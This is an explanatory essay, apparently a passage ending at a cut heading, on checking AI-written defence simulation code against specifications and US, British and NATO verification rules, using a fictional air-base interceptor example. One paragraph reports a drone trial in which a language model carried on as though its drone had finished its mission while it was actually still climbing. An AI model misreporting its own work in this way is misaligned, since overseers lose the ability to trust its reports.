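# Checking AI-written simulation code used for defence decisions when no one has read all of it

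## Defence simulations written by AI, and why running them is not enough

A defence simulation is a computer program that plays out a military situation over time. Simulated aircraft fly, radars search, missiles hit or miss, and the program reports the losses. The US Department of Defense, in *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), defines a model as a representation of a system or process, and a simulation as a method for carrying a model forward in time. Defence ministries depend on these programs because they cannot stage the wars they plan for. They must decide how many missile batteries to buy, or whether a new fighter is worth its price, years before anyone could observe the result.

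American analysts sort these programs by scope, and those with wider scope include less detail. *A History of United States Military Simulation* (Hill and Miller, 2017) describes a hierarchy with engineering models at the bottom. These model single systems or components and often cover only seconds. Engagement-level simulations follow a fight between a few platforms for minutes or a few hours. Brawler, for example, models aircraft and missile flight, radar, jamming and the decisions of individual pilots. Mission-level simulations such as EADSIM combine many aircraft, missiles and air defences for hours or a few days. Campaign-level simulations such as THUNDER cover weeks or months of simulated war and model air wings and army corps as whole units.

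Each level also takes inputs from more detailed models. A campaign simulation uses loss rates for air combat, which analysts obtain by running an air-combat simulation. That simulation uses the probability that a particular weapon kills a particular target, which comes from a still more detailed model. A wrong number from a detailed model therefore reaches the campaign simulation as an entry in a table, and the analyst who runs that simulation may never see the code that produced the number.

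Large defence decisions rest on simulation results. In the 1990s the US Air Force wanted to know whether the F-22 fighter would be much more effective in air combat than existing aircraft, and, as Hill and Miller recount, it needed an answer before anyone had built the F-22. Analysts modelled the planned aircraft and its likely opponents and ran them against each other in many scenarios. Procurement, force sizing and logistics planning all draw on simulations of this kind, and so, increasingly, do wargames, in which people make the decisions. In March 2026 more than 150 people took part in a two-week Air Force wargame that used simulation to help settle outcomes and sent findings on force design to the service's Secretary and Chief of Staff, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026). The US Naval War College's Global 21 had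 over 700 participants across nine 20-hour days, and *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, calls simulation "the heartbeat of the adjudication process" there. Adjudication means deciding what happened, such as whether the radar saw the aircraft, whether the missile hit, or how many ships sank. An error in the code that does this, called adjudication code, can change the answer the ministry gets.

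### What AI now writes

Until recently, people wrote nearly all of this material by hand. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, now produce a good deal of it from written requests. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, place the uses of AI in simulation on a continuum from assisting the modeller to almost completely replacing them. In defence work, the AI may have written the inputs for an existing simulator, the scripts that govern how simulated forces behave, or the entire simulator, and it helps to ask which.

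GenWar, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), is a prominent case of AI-written inputs. It works with the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM). DSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre, describes AFSIM as a government-owned framework used mainly by people in acquisition, operations analysis and research. AFSIM provides platforms, sensors and weapons as software objects, but the user has to supply the scenario, which consists of the forces on each side, their tactics and the terrain. Preparing a scenario often takes a team of specialists a month or more, according to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools*. Kelly Diaz of APL told a conference that after a week of AFSIM training she still could not do anything in it.

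Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a human analyst writes a concept of operations, codes it into AFSIM and examines the output. APL tested whether a language model could do the analyst's job and found that it could. In the resulting tool, GenWar Sim, a player describes an intended action in plain English, the language model translates the description into AFSIM inputs, and AFSIM computes the outcome. Results come back within about a minute, according to AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*. APL also plans to add AI players that propose and test their own moves.

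APL argues that this arrangement is safe because the language model only translates. AFSIM does the physics and rejects nonsensical inputs, so the language model cannot, for example, land sixteen aircraft on the moon. This protects against impossible inputs, but does much less to catch inputs that are possible but wrong. Suppose a planner asks for a patrol with its radars on and the translation leaves them off. An aircraft can fly either patrol, so AFSIM has no physical reason to reject the input, and the planner gets physically sound results for the wrong patrol. A specialist might spot the error in the scenario file, but the description of Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* includes novices among the intended users, and a novice would struggle to read that file.

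The developers have fairly modest aims for the tool, though users may want more from it. Diaz told AFCEA's magazine that modelling studies lasting three to twelve months work at a very different level of detail, and that GenWar Sim's value lies in better-informed discussion. Breaking Defense reports that parts of the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence community have asked for versions that run on classified networks. The Air Force's own system, WarMatrix, accepts a commander's intent in natural language and uses AFSIM to adjudicate every engagement. In its *WarMatrix* slides, the Air Force promises "confident investment and operational decisions at speed". Outside the United States, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese method in which a language model assembles complete combat scenarios from generated segments.

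AI can also write behaviour scripts, which set out what a simulated unit does under certain conditions, such as approaching any hostile force it detects within 20 km. In *On-Demand Intelligent Agent Generation*, Stensrud, Gibson and King (2025) describe an "agent factory" they built at the training company CAE. The user lists conditions and responses in English, and a small language model, Phi-4 Mini, writes a Python script that the simulator consults at every time step. They considered having a language model choose each action while the simulation ran, but decided against it, partly because of the computing it would require and partly because no one could have inspected the logic behind an action, as people can with a script.

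Yet the same paper recommends treating the scripts as "disposable commodities", which an operator generates for one scenario and then throws away. At present a person reads each script for bugs, runs it, watches the simulated unit and makes corrections. Stensrud and colleagues acknowledge that these manual steps limit throughput and hope to hand the checking to a testing framework also based on a language model. The factory has supplied both friendly and enemy units for US exercises in the Pacific, mostly as background activity around the main event.

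A small trial by Stensrud and colleagues gives some idea of the errors the human reader has been catching. Of eight scripts for procedures, in which a unit must do things in a set order, seven ran. The average score for doing what the prompt asked was 0.756, counting the script that failed to run as zero. The seven working scripts averaged about 0.86, so roughly one requested action or condition in seven was missing or wrong. Eight is a tiny sample, and a stronger model would probably score higher. But the researchers trace some of the faulty logic to careless wording in the requests, and a better model cannot reliably recover what the user failed to write down.

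In a trial by Australian defence scientists, language models wrote Python code to fly a simulated drone (Crase, Pywell and Rosser, 2025, *AI Large Language Models for control of uncrewed aerial systems*). The code generally worked, though not consistently at the first attempt. One drone took off and kept climbing, while the language model continued as if the drone had flown north and finished its mission. Once the model detected such a failure, or a user pointed it out, the model quickly produced revised code that often worked. The repair depended on noticing the failure, which was easy when the drone kept climbing.

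When AI writes the whole simulator, the code is not built on an older, better-known program. Edward Farren, who cannot code, describes making one this way in *I 'Vibe-Coded' a Wargame in 30 minutes*, from the wargaming network Fight Club International. He gave ChatGPT the rules and an image of the map from a board wargame about capturing a bridge, and had a playable version in less than half an hour. Turning it into a stable game for military education took another 20 to 25 hours, more than 300 prompts and at least 60 numbered builds.

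Some of the faults in those hours were obvious, as when new artwork made the units vanish from the board. Others were in how the game modelled combat. A drone overhead could block a ground unit's line of sight, because the code treated both as objects on the map. The enemy opened fire at maximum range and used up its ammunition, because the code had a rule for when a defender may fire but none for when it would choose to wait. "A successful syntax check proved very little," Farren writes. He found such faults by playing the game and disliking what he saw, and by the end he was managing code he could not read. Nobody has validated the game's combat probabilities, and Farren warns against using it to predict weapon performance or force requirements. Another member of the network, Sam Katz, has built a simulation of long-term force design by the same method.

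*What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (Chretien, 2026) describes how Joseph Chretien, a retired US Army simulation officer, used AI to help turn his board game about military supply into a Python program and run 1,000 campaigns. The first version measured supply lines as straight-line distances. This looked reasonable and produced a number for every convoy, but the lines ran directly through mountains. Later rounds revealed what he calls ghost trucks, and stalemates created by the code itself. Each time Chretien noticed an implausible result, he traced it to a rule or an assumption, revised the program and ran it again. He considers these errors more valuable than the final table of wins and losses. However, this method finds only the faults whose results look odd to an expert.

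### What "it works" can mean

Running a program shows that a computer can carry out its instructions, but not whether anyone should rely on the answer. Defence organisations divide that second question into three parts, which the Department of Defense defines in Instruction 5000.61 (2024).

Verification is checking that the code does what its specification says. The specification is the written statement of what the simulation must compute, including its assumptions. Officially, the simulation must "accurately represent the developer's conceptual description and specifications". Chretien's straight supply lines were a failure of verification because the program ignored the routes and chokepoints already in the board game.

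Validation is checking that the simulation matches the real world well enough for its purpose. Farren's game could follow its rules exactly and still fail validation, because nobody has compared its hit percentages with those of real weapons. Under the official definition, accuracy is a matter of degree, judged by the "specific intended use", meaning the particular decision or question at hand. For example, a crude radar model might be good enough for teaching cadets but useless for choosing between two radars.

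Accreditation is an official's decision that a simulation may be used for one stated purpose. A simulator accredited for training therefore needs separate accreditation for procurement. The Department requires verification, validation and accreditation for simulations that support its decisions.

In software testing, a silent fault is an error that lets the program run normally and return a plausible wrong answer. The straight supply lines were a silent fault until Chretien became suspicious. The drone that climbed for ever was not, because anyone watching could see the error. A test oracle is the source a tester uses to determine the right answer, such as last month's payslips for a payroll program. Simulations often lack an oracle because they are built to study things that can't be observed directly. The Air Force, for example, simulated the F-22 because it had no F-22 to observe. Without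 an oracle, a tester has nothing to check a plausible number against, and a silent fault can go unnoticed for as long as the program is in service.

### An invented example: forty missiles and an air base

This example is fictional. A defence ministry has four air-defence batteries at an air base and must decide whether to pay for two more. An AI system wrote the simulator that will inform the decision. The simulator has 60,000 lines of code in 3,000 functions, and no one has read all of it. It includes the adjudication code for interceptors, the missiles that a battery fires at incoming missiles.

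In the specification for that part, forty missiles attack the base. Each battery holds 16 interceptors, and each interceptor hits with probability 0.7, independently of every other shot. The defenders spread their shots evenly, so no missile gets a second shot until every missile has one, or a third until every missile has two. They fix this allotment before the attack and do not change it. A missile that gets through is called a leaker, and the ministry wants to know the expected number of leakers, meaning the average over many simulated attacks.

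A person can work out by hand the probability that a missile gets past several interceptors. If each interceptor misses with probability 0.3, a missile that faces two gets through only if both miss, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. For three interceptors, the probability is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027.

Four batteries hold 64 interceptors. After one shot at each of the 40 missiles, 24 interceptors remain, so 24 missiles face two shots and 16 face one. The expected number of leakers is

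24 × 0.09 + 16 × 0.3 = 2.16 + 4.80 = 6.96.

Six batteries hold 96 interceptors. Two shots at every missile use 80 of them, and the remaining 16 provide a third shot at 16 missiles. The expected number is

16 × 0.027 + 24 × 0.09 = 0.43 + 2.16 = 2.59.

Two more batteries would thus cut the expected number of leakers by more than 60 per cent. The ministry will have to judge whether that is worth the price.

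The AI-written code contains one fault. To decide a shot, a simulation of this sort draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts a hit if the number is below 0.7. The program should make a fresh draw for every shot. Instead it does this:

```
for missile in attack:
    draw = random()
    for shot in shots_at(missile):
        if draw < 0.7:
            missile.destroyed = True
```

The second line should be inside the loop over shots, just before the comparison with 0.7. Where it is now, the program draws one random number per missile and reuses it for every interceptor fired at that missile. If the number is below 0.7, the first shot hits. Otherwise every shot misses, because each one compares the same number with 0.7. A missile therefore gets through with probability 0.3 whether it faces one interceptor or ten, so the expected number of leakers from forty missiles is 12.0.

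| Batteries | Interceptors | Correct expected leakers | Leakers the faulty code reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 6.96 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 96 | 2.59 | 12.0 |

A ministry that trusted the faulty figures would conclude that the two extra batteries were worthless, decide not to buy them, and leave the base exposed.

The program runs without crashing or printing a warning, and the count of leakers varies from run to run, as it should. The average also looks plausible, since interceptors that hit 70 per cent of the time appear to stop 70 per cent of the missiles. An analyst who wondered why more batteries did not help could easily think of a military reason, such as an attack too heavy for the defence to absorb. Extra runs would not reveal the fault either, because they only make the estimate of the faulty program's average more precise. A thousand runs would put that estimate within about 0.2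 of 12.0.

The fault also has no effect in small cases. With two batteries there are 32 interceptors for 40 missiles, no missile faces more than one shot, and the correct and faulty code both give 17.6 expected leakers. A programmer who tested the simulator with one missile and one interceptor would see the interceptor hit about seven times in ten, as the specification requires.

This is a failure of verification as defined above, because the specification calls for independent shots and the code does not provide them. The specification's assumption of independence might also fail validation. Real interceptors fired at one missile may well fail together, for example because a decoy fools them all, and then 6.96 and 2.59 would be too optimistic. The faulty program computes the extreme case, in which every shot at a missile has the same result as the first, although nobody at the ministry chose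 that assumption.

Anyone who did the calculation by hand for four and six batteries would catch the error at once. But the ministry commissioned 60,000 lines of code because it also wanted to include radar coverage, terrain, decoys, reloading and damage to the runway. With all of those included, nobody can do the calculation by hand, so there is no other figure to compare with the simulation's result.

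## Setting the standard: the decision at stake and the rules that apply

The ministry has no known answer to compare the air-base simulator's results with, so it has to rely on checking the code. It cannot check all 60,000 lines equally thoroughly, and how carefully it should check each part depends on what it will do with the results. Checking therefore starts with a written statement of the intended use. Under Instruction 5000.61, the Department of Defense expects this statement to cover the class of problem, how analysts will apply the simulation, and what kind of output they will use.

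For the air base, the statement might read as follows. The ministry will use the simulator to decide whether to buy two more batteries for this base. Analysts will run the forty-missile attack many times with four batteries and many times with six, and compare the average number of leakers. Approval for this use would not cover a study of where to place the batteries or of an eighty-missile attack.

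### What a wrong answer would cost

If the simulator understates the value of the extra batteries, the ministry could decide not to buy them, and on the correct figures about four more missiles would get through in each attack. If it overstates their value, the ministry could waste the price of two batteries. In both cases the harm comes from a wrong decision, and many errors in the code would not change the decision.

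Suppose the ministry decides in advance that the batteries are worth buying if they stop at least two more missiles per attack. The correct saving is 6.96 − 2.59 = 4.37 missiles, so a fault makes the ministry wrongly decline to buy only if it understates the saving by more than 2.37 missiles. The table compares the fault in the example with two other invented ones.

| Fault | Leakers, 4 batteries | Leakers, 6 batteries | Missiles saved | Decision |
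|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.96 | 2.59 | 4.37 | Buy |
| Each battery starts with 14 interceptors instead of 16 | 8.64 | 3.35 | 5.29 | Buy |
| The program ignores the scenario file and always uses four batteries | 6.96 | 6.96 | 0 | Do not buy |
| The program draws one random number per missile | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 | Do not buy |

The missing interceptors make both counts wrong but do not change the decision. They could change a different decision, such as one where the ministry would buy only if six batteries kept the expected number of leakers below three. The correct figure of 2.59 would then support buying, and the faulty 3.35 would not. Whether a fault affects the decision can therefore depend on the threshold, which is a good reason to write the threshold down before anyone sees a result.

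### Sorting the code by consequence

Now that the decision is fixed, the ministry can sort the code by how much each part could change it. Of the simulator's 3,000 functions, 150 are adjudication code. At an average of 20 lines each, they come to about 3,000 lines, or 5 per cent of the program. This code includes the misplaced random draw and the function that allots interceptors to missiles. That function does not strictly decide hits or losses, but the ministry has included it because it affects the count of leakers just as directly.

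The other 2,850 functions mostly handle data or display results. Data handling includes reading the scenario file, loading weapon tables and averaging the runs. Faults here can do as much harm as faults in adjudication code, as the ignored scenario file illustrates, but some of the checks take little effort. The program can print the inputs it loaded, and an analyst can compare them with the specification. Display code draws the map and the charts. A chart with swapped labels could mislead a minister, but anyone can compare the chart with the underlying figures.

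Sorting functions by name would be risky. The straight supply lines in Chretien's wargame came from a fault in a distance calculation, which someone sorting quickly might have classed as geography. Python also allows a function that draws the map to mark a missile as destroyed. It would be safer to start from the number the ministry will use and work backwards, listing every function that can affect it. Software tools can do much of this tracing. Each function on the list needs a check that matches its effect, and the ministry may well end up with more than 150 functions in the top group.

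The Pentagon has also published guidance that sorts code by risk, though it addresses a different kind of harm. Code.mil's draft *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation* recommends AI for repetitive code, test outlines and documentation, but advises against using it to write login controls, encryption, or software tied to life, safety, "kinetic effects" or weapons systems. An air-defence simulator calculates kinetic effects without causing any, so it is unclear whether the advice covers the air-base code. If it does, the AI should not have written the 150 functions.

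### Who must do what

Under Instruction 5000.61, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets policy and standards. The heads of the Department of Defense's components, which include the military services and the defence agencies, must ensure that simulations are verified and validated throughout their lives and accredited for each specific use. The component that develops, modifies or uses a simulation must provide the resources for this work. A separate department manual sets further rules for simulations used in operational and live-fire testing.

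Some agencies have final authority over whether part of a simulation is realistic. If the air base were American, the Defense Intelligence Agency would be the final validation authority for the attacking missiles, because they belong to a foreign force. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency would be responsible for the terrain. Neither role involves checking that the code follows its specification, so both agencies could approve their parts of the simulator even if it still contained the misplaced draw.

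The Department of Defense also sets a minimum record. The record must identify the version of the simulation, its intended use, the criteria for accepting it, the checks and their results, the known limitations, and the authority that made the accreditation decision. Identifying the version matters particularly when AI writes the code, because an AI system can rewrite thousands of lines in a day, and the evidence for one version may not apply to the next. The department's instruction has no special provision for AI-written code, and it does not require the people who check a simulation to be independent of those who built it. It requires the checking effort to match the importance, risk and impact of using the results, which is the official basis for sorting code by consequence.

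Instruction 5000.61 recommends Military Standard 3022, the Department of Defense's *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulations* (2008). The standard provides templates for four documents, which different groups normally prepare at different times. The instruction does not specify who writes or signs each one, and practice varies between services. The table shows a common division of the work, which the ministry in the example could adopt. An agent here is a person or team appointed to do the job.

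| Document | What it covers | Who writes it | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation plan | Intended use, acceptance criteria, evidence needed | Accreditation agent | The official who will make the decision |
| Verification and validation plan | Checks to carry out, and who will do them | Verification and validation agent | Head of the checking team |
| Verification and validation report | Results, limitations, remaining risks | Verification and validation agent | Head of the checking team |
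| Accreditation report | Evidence compared with the criteria, and the decision | Accreditation agent | The official who makes the decision |

The accreditation plan should fix the criteria before the checking team reports, so that nobody can relax them to accept a result they like. But all four documents can be complete and properly signed while the simulator still wrongly draws one random number per missile, because the templates only organise the evidence the checkers collect and cannot make up for missing tests.

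The US Army's own regulation, *AR 5–11* (2025), devotes a chapter to verification, validation and accreditation and another to configuration management, the control of versions and changes. The April 2025 edition also incorporates the Army's 2024 directive on modern software development. The detailed procedures for following the regulation are in a pamphlet for developers and sponsors (US Army, 1999), which is still listed as active but predates AI-written code by more than two decades.

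### The American rules on AI-written code

Specific rules took effect on 8 September 2026 with the Department of War's Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026). Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Paragraphs 3.5, on secure development, and 3.6, on AI, matter most for the air-base simulator.

Paragraph 3.5 applies to software whether a person or an AI wrote it. Software on the department's networks needs machine-readable evidence of its components, its security and the integrity of its build. Developers must keep an inventory of components (a software bill of materials) and use an automated build process that protects the code from tampering. They must also test the software against requirements in at least eight areas, including access controls, encryption, safety and recovery from failure.

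The air-base simulator could do well on nearly all of this, with an accurate inventory, a secure build and sound encryption, and its fault would still make it report 12.0 leakers. However, paragraph 3.5 also calls for continuous testing of whether software is effective in its mission. Such testing could expose the fault, provided someone designs a test in which missiles face more than one shot.

Under paragraph 3.6, AI-generated code counts as "unverified input", and developers remain fully accountable for its security, functionality and integrity. Each component must set up a risk-based review. At a minimum, a human must review and approve AI-generated changes to "security- or safety-critical functionality".

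All AI-generated code, including scripts and automated tests, must also go through the "same or similar rigorous code review" and security testing as code that people write. Before the code joins a codebase, reviewers must explicitly check it for security weaknesses, safety implications, "logical errors, subtle bugs" and licensing problems, among other things. The misplaced draw is a subtle logical error, so it is one of the problems they must check for.

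Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, interpreted the wording on accountability as suggesting that personnel could be held responsible if things go badly. That gives developers a reason to be careful but no method for finding one misplaced line among 60,000.

### Must someone read every line?

The instruction can be read in two ways. On the stricter reading, someone has to read all the code. The review duty covers all AI-generated code, with no exemption for large volumes, and programmers ordinarily use "code review" to mean that a colleague reads the change. The Code.mil draft says that AI-assisted code must undergo human review and that teams should treat AI output like a submission from a junior developer.

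The looser reading fits the instruction's wording better. The instruction requires AI-written code to receive the same or similar review as human-written code, and it doesn't require anyone to read human-written code line by line. It separately requires human approval for critical functions, which would add little if people already had to read and approve everything. The Department of War also tells teams to automate testing and compliance checks as far as is practical. Its glossary doesn't define "code review".

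On this reading, every line needs some form of explicit review, but not necessarily by a person. A team could use automated tools, or a second AI system, for most of the air-base simulator and still comply. The instruction also sets no pace for human review, so a careless auditor might accept one engineer's approval of 60,000 lines in an afternoon. The ministry therefore needs its own rule for each group of functions, stating who or what reviews them and what evidence the review must produce.

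Where the instruction applies, even small pieces of code, such as the "disposable" behaviour scripts that Stensrud and colleagues proposed, need review before use. It is less clear whether scenario files count. The instruction's definition of software includes a series of rules that cause a computer to perform an operation, and a file that orders a simulated patrol to switch on its radars arguably fits that definition. If it does, a tool as fast as GenWar Sim could comply only if most of the review were automatic.

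### Is a simulation for a purchase safety-critical?

The answer matters because human approval is compulsory only for functions that are critical to security or safety. The glossary doesn't define "safety-critical". Engineers normally use the term for software whose failure could directly kill or injure someone, such as the code that controls a missile launcher. The air-base simulator doesn't meet that standard, because it runs on an analyst's computer and its failure would endanger nobody nearby.

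There is also a reasonable case for a narrower definition. If the ministry believes the false figures, it will not buy the batteries, and people at the base may die as a result. But officials make that decision, and they can consult other evidence. A definition that covered every calculation behind a risky decision would also cover budget spreadsheets and intelligence summaries. The narrower definition is more natural, and a programme office would probably adopt it.

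As a result, AI-written code that locks the simulator's login screen would need human approval because it is critical to security, but AI-written code that decides how many missiles hit the base might not. The instruction lets components require more, because human approval of critical functions is only the minimum for a risk-based review. Instruction 5000.61 ties the checking effort to the impact of the decision, which is a reason to go beyond that minimum. The ministry in the example should treat its 150 adjudication functions as if they were safety-critical and require a named person to review and approve each change to them. For the rest of the code, it can decide how much human reading the consequences justify.

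### Software that starts as research

Instruction 8430.01 does not apply to software developed under four categories of the defence budget: basic research, applied research, advanced technology development, and advanced component development and prototypes. The exemption ends when the software "transitions into acquisition or operational use". The exemption lets researchers experiment freely, but it suits simulators badly because a prototype can become useful for real decisions without anyone formally adopting it.

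Suppose researchers had built the air-base simulator as a prototype. They could have accumulated 60,000 lines of AI-written code without the reviews in paragraph 3.6 and without recording which models wrote it. Once the ministry put the simulator into use, the whole instruction would apply. The instruction requires review before code joins the codebase, and it would be too late for that. The developers might also be unable to reconstruct the missing records. They could request an exception through the instruction's procedure or review the whole program late.

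It is also uncertain when the exemption would end. If an analyst runs the prototype once and puts the result in a purchasing paper, the ministry has used the software to inform an acquisition, but the software has arguably not moved into acquisition or operational use. A research team could claim in good faith that the prototype was still exempt. Instruction 5000.61 has no exclusion for research budgets, so the prototype would need accreditation before anyone relied on that one run. The simplest precaution is to keep records and review the adjudication code from the start whenever a purchase might depend on it.

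### British and NATO rules

The British Ministry of Defence's AI directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, mainly covers systems that contain AI and has no rule specific to AI-written code. Although an AI wrote the air-base simulator, the finished simulator is ordinary code with no AI inside, so many of the directive's requirements fit it poorly.

The Ministry of Defence directive JSP 936 says that products made with the help of AI must be clearly identified as such. For high-risk products, the person who owns the risk of a resulting decision should also have information on how the AI was used and assured. JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones, so only the disclosure is compulsory. The directive gives documents and images as examples of products and doesn't mention code, but the requirement probably applies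 to a simulator that informs a purchase, which seems to be the kind of case it is meant to cover. The directive also recommends that a subject expert make additional checks on AI output that supports important or risky decisions.

JSP 936 sorts whole projects by ethical risk, whereas the air-base exercise sorts functions. The organisation running the project can approve minor and moderate risks, but major ones go to a defence-level committee, and severe or critical ones go to one of the ministry's most senior officials or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The rating depends on the risk that would remain if the planned controls worked as intended. This is a weakness for AI-written code, because a team that promises thorough code checking can lower its rating, and so the seniority of the person who approves the project, before anyone has shown that the checking finds faults.

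Britain has a separate policy for simulations, JSP 939. The December 2023 version, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Policy for Modelling & Simulation (M&S)* (2023), treats every simulation as non-compliant until a technical authority has assessed it and the head of that authority has endorsed the result. But the companion guidance describes a single underlying rule, which is value for money across defence. Assessors ask whether a project reuses existing models, makes its own available to others and follows common standards, so the air-base simulator could pass with its fault uncorrected.

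For operational analysis, the kind of study in the example, the government's general guidance on analysis applies instead of JSP 939. The revised edition of that guidance is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). A preliminary draft of its chapter *Proportionality* requires all analysis to be assured in proportion to its potential effect, size and complexity. It also requires the person who assures the work to be independent of the analyst, with the degree of separation depending partly on the importance of the output. This independence requirement is a useful addition to the American rules, because someone who did not commission or prompt the air-base code has less reason to assume that the AI understood the request.

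British rules may soon have to cover more AI-written code. In the Ministry of Defence's open letter *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the defence leadership said it aimed to make the most advanced AI models available at every level of classification as soon as possible. The letter also lists developing the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI among the work still to do.

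NATO offers less guidance. According to the Ministry of Defence, the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI in 2024. Such a standard may help allies judge systems that contain AI but, like JSP 936, it could easily fail to cover a conventional program that an AI wrote.

The ministry in the example can combine the stronger parts of these rules in its accreditation plan. It can require human approval of the 150 adjudication functions, make the checkers independent of the developers, and tell the deciding official that an AI wrote the simulator. A human reviewer would then read the misplaced draw as part of about 3,000 lines of code instead of 60,000. The reviewer would still have to recognise it as an error, and would need a specification that explicitly requires a separate random draw for each shot.

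## Writing the specification and checking the code against it

Drawing one random number per missile is valid Python, so a reviewer can call the air-base code wrong only by pointing to a written rule. The ministry should have a complete specification before anyone checks the code, and preferably before the AI writes any.

### What a specification contains

The air-base simulator resembles an agent-based model, in which individual units follow rules and the overall result comes from their interactions. *VISA* (He, 2026) proposes a format for specifying such a model in eight tables. Four tables cover the units: their types, their variables, what they can observe about each other, and the functions that govern their behaviour. The other four cover outside data, inputs and outputs, the schedule that sets the order in which the functions run, and the criteria for judging the results. Software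 can then apply nineteen rules to check that the tables fit together, for example that the schedule covers the functions.

According to He, researchers who tried to rebuild older models from their published descriptions often found nothing about the order in which units act or how the program handles randomness. The air-base specification needs to state both. A short version of the part that governs interceptors might look like this.

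| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Entities | 40 identical missiles attack. The base has up to six batteries, and each battery holds 16 interceptors. |
| Order of events | Before the attack, the program allots all interceptors to missiles as evenly as possible. The allotment then stays fixed. |
| Probability rule | Each interceptor hits with probability 0.7. |
| Probability rule | Each shot has its own independent draw. |
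| Equation | A missile that faces *n* shots gets through with probability 0.3ⁿ. |
| Output | The average number of leakers per attack, over at least 1,000 simulated attacks. |
| Assumption | Nothing, such as a decoy, makes several interceptors miss together. |
| Units | Distances in kilometres, times in seconds, probabilities between 0 and 1. |
| Limits | The program stops with an error message if a scenario has more than 40 missiles or six batteries. |

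The rule about independent draws exposes the fault. The equation below it follows from the two probability rules and gives a checker a number to look for, such as 9 per cent for a missile that faces two shots. The assumption about decoys is for the official who will rely on the results, and testing it belongs to validation.

The word "identical" also saves the specification a rule. With four batteries, 24 of the 40 missiles face a second shot, and because the missiles are all alike, it does not matter which 24. If the ministry later added a few missiles aimed at the runway, it would have to write a rule for choosing them, or the AI would choose its own.

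Someone with authority must approve the specification, and it should not be the person who prompts the AI. The official who will decide on accreditation already signs the plan that states the intended use, and could sign the specification at the same time. That official is unlikely to check every formula, so an air-defence specialist should first approve the rules for interceptors, and an intelligence analyst should approve the figures for the enemy missiles. Later changes to the specification need the same approvals.

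The approvers should refuse a specification that an AI has derived from the finished code. If the code wrongly makes only one random draw per missile, that specification would list one draw per missile as a requirement, and the code would match it despite the error.

### Why a prompt is not a specification

Suppose an analyst had typed this request instead:

> Simulate forty missiles attacking an air base. Each battery has 16 interceptors, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. Compare four batteries with six and report the average number of missiles that get through.

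The faulty program satisfies every sentence of the prompt, because even with one draw per missile, any single interceptor hits 70 per cent of the time. The prompt does not specify whether two interceptors fired at the same missile can fail together, or how the defenders share out their shots. A capable AI system would probably assume that interceptors fail independently, as most programmers would. But if it did not, a reviewer with only the prompt would have no grounds for calling the code wrong.

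Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much such omissions matter. They asked 72 people who had taken courses in software requirements to use ChatGPT-4o to write a small Python program, such as one that suggests free times for a meeting. The task descriptions deliberately left several rules unstated. One group could start prompting straight away. A second group first filled in a template with headings such as goal, inputs, outputs and constraints. The third group's template also asked for invariants (properties that must hold in every run), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

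The full template reduced test failures by 47.2 per cent and violations of invariants by 66.1 per cent, while the simple template reduced test failures by only 8.7 per cent. Independence between shots is an invariant, and few people would think to write it down under a heading such as "goal". People without the full template overestimated the correctness of their programs by about 23 percentage points.

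The drawback of the full template was that more of its programs lost some previously correct behaviour when the researchers added a new requirement, although each affected program lost less. ChatGPT-4o is an old model, and each task was meant to take less than an hour, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how a current system would perform when writing 60,000 lines. A better model will more often supply the usual rule where the specification gives none, but that rule will be wrong where the ministry wants an unusual one.

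Asking the AI for the same program ten times and looking for disagreement often fails to expose a vague prompt, as Richter and Papadakis (2026) found with three models in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. The models repeatedly returned the largest number of any kind, but the intended answer was the largest whole number.

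The models consistently followed a single wrong reading in more than 10 per cent of the tasks in one standard collection of programming problems and in 32 per cent of another. When the researchers made the descriptions in the first collection vaguer, the figure rose above 50 per cent. Ten air-base simulators written from the analyst's prompt could therefore all report 12.0 leakers because they share the same misreading, and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

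However, adding detail to a prompt can make the code worse. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) analyses 47 problems on which models consistently did better with less precise wording. In one, stating that a number was prime steered the model towards a technique for primes when the problem needed a general method. This is a good reason to keep incidental facts out of a prompt, and a team might reasonably give the AI a shorter text than the full specification. The checkers still need the full version, because they have to know every rule the program must obey.

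Even a written rule can go unnoticed. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, rebuilt a published simulation in which 24 AI agents repeatedly choose between two letters and earn points for matching each other. The original paper mentions that the AI answers as an outside observer, not as a player. With that instruction, 7 of 20 runs settled on one letter. When the researchers addressed the AI as a player, all 20 settled on that letter. Other changes, such as a different format for the agents' memory, had no detectable effect. The researchers used a different AI model from the original, so the result applies only to their version. Still, it supports giving the independent draw its own line, rather than a few words at the end of a sentence about hit probability, as in the ministry's original description.

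### Checking the code against one line

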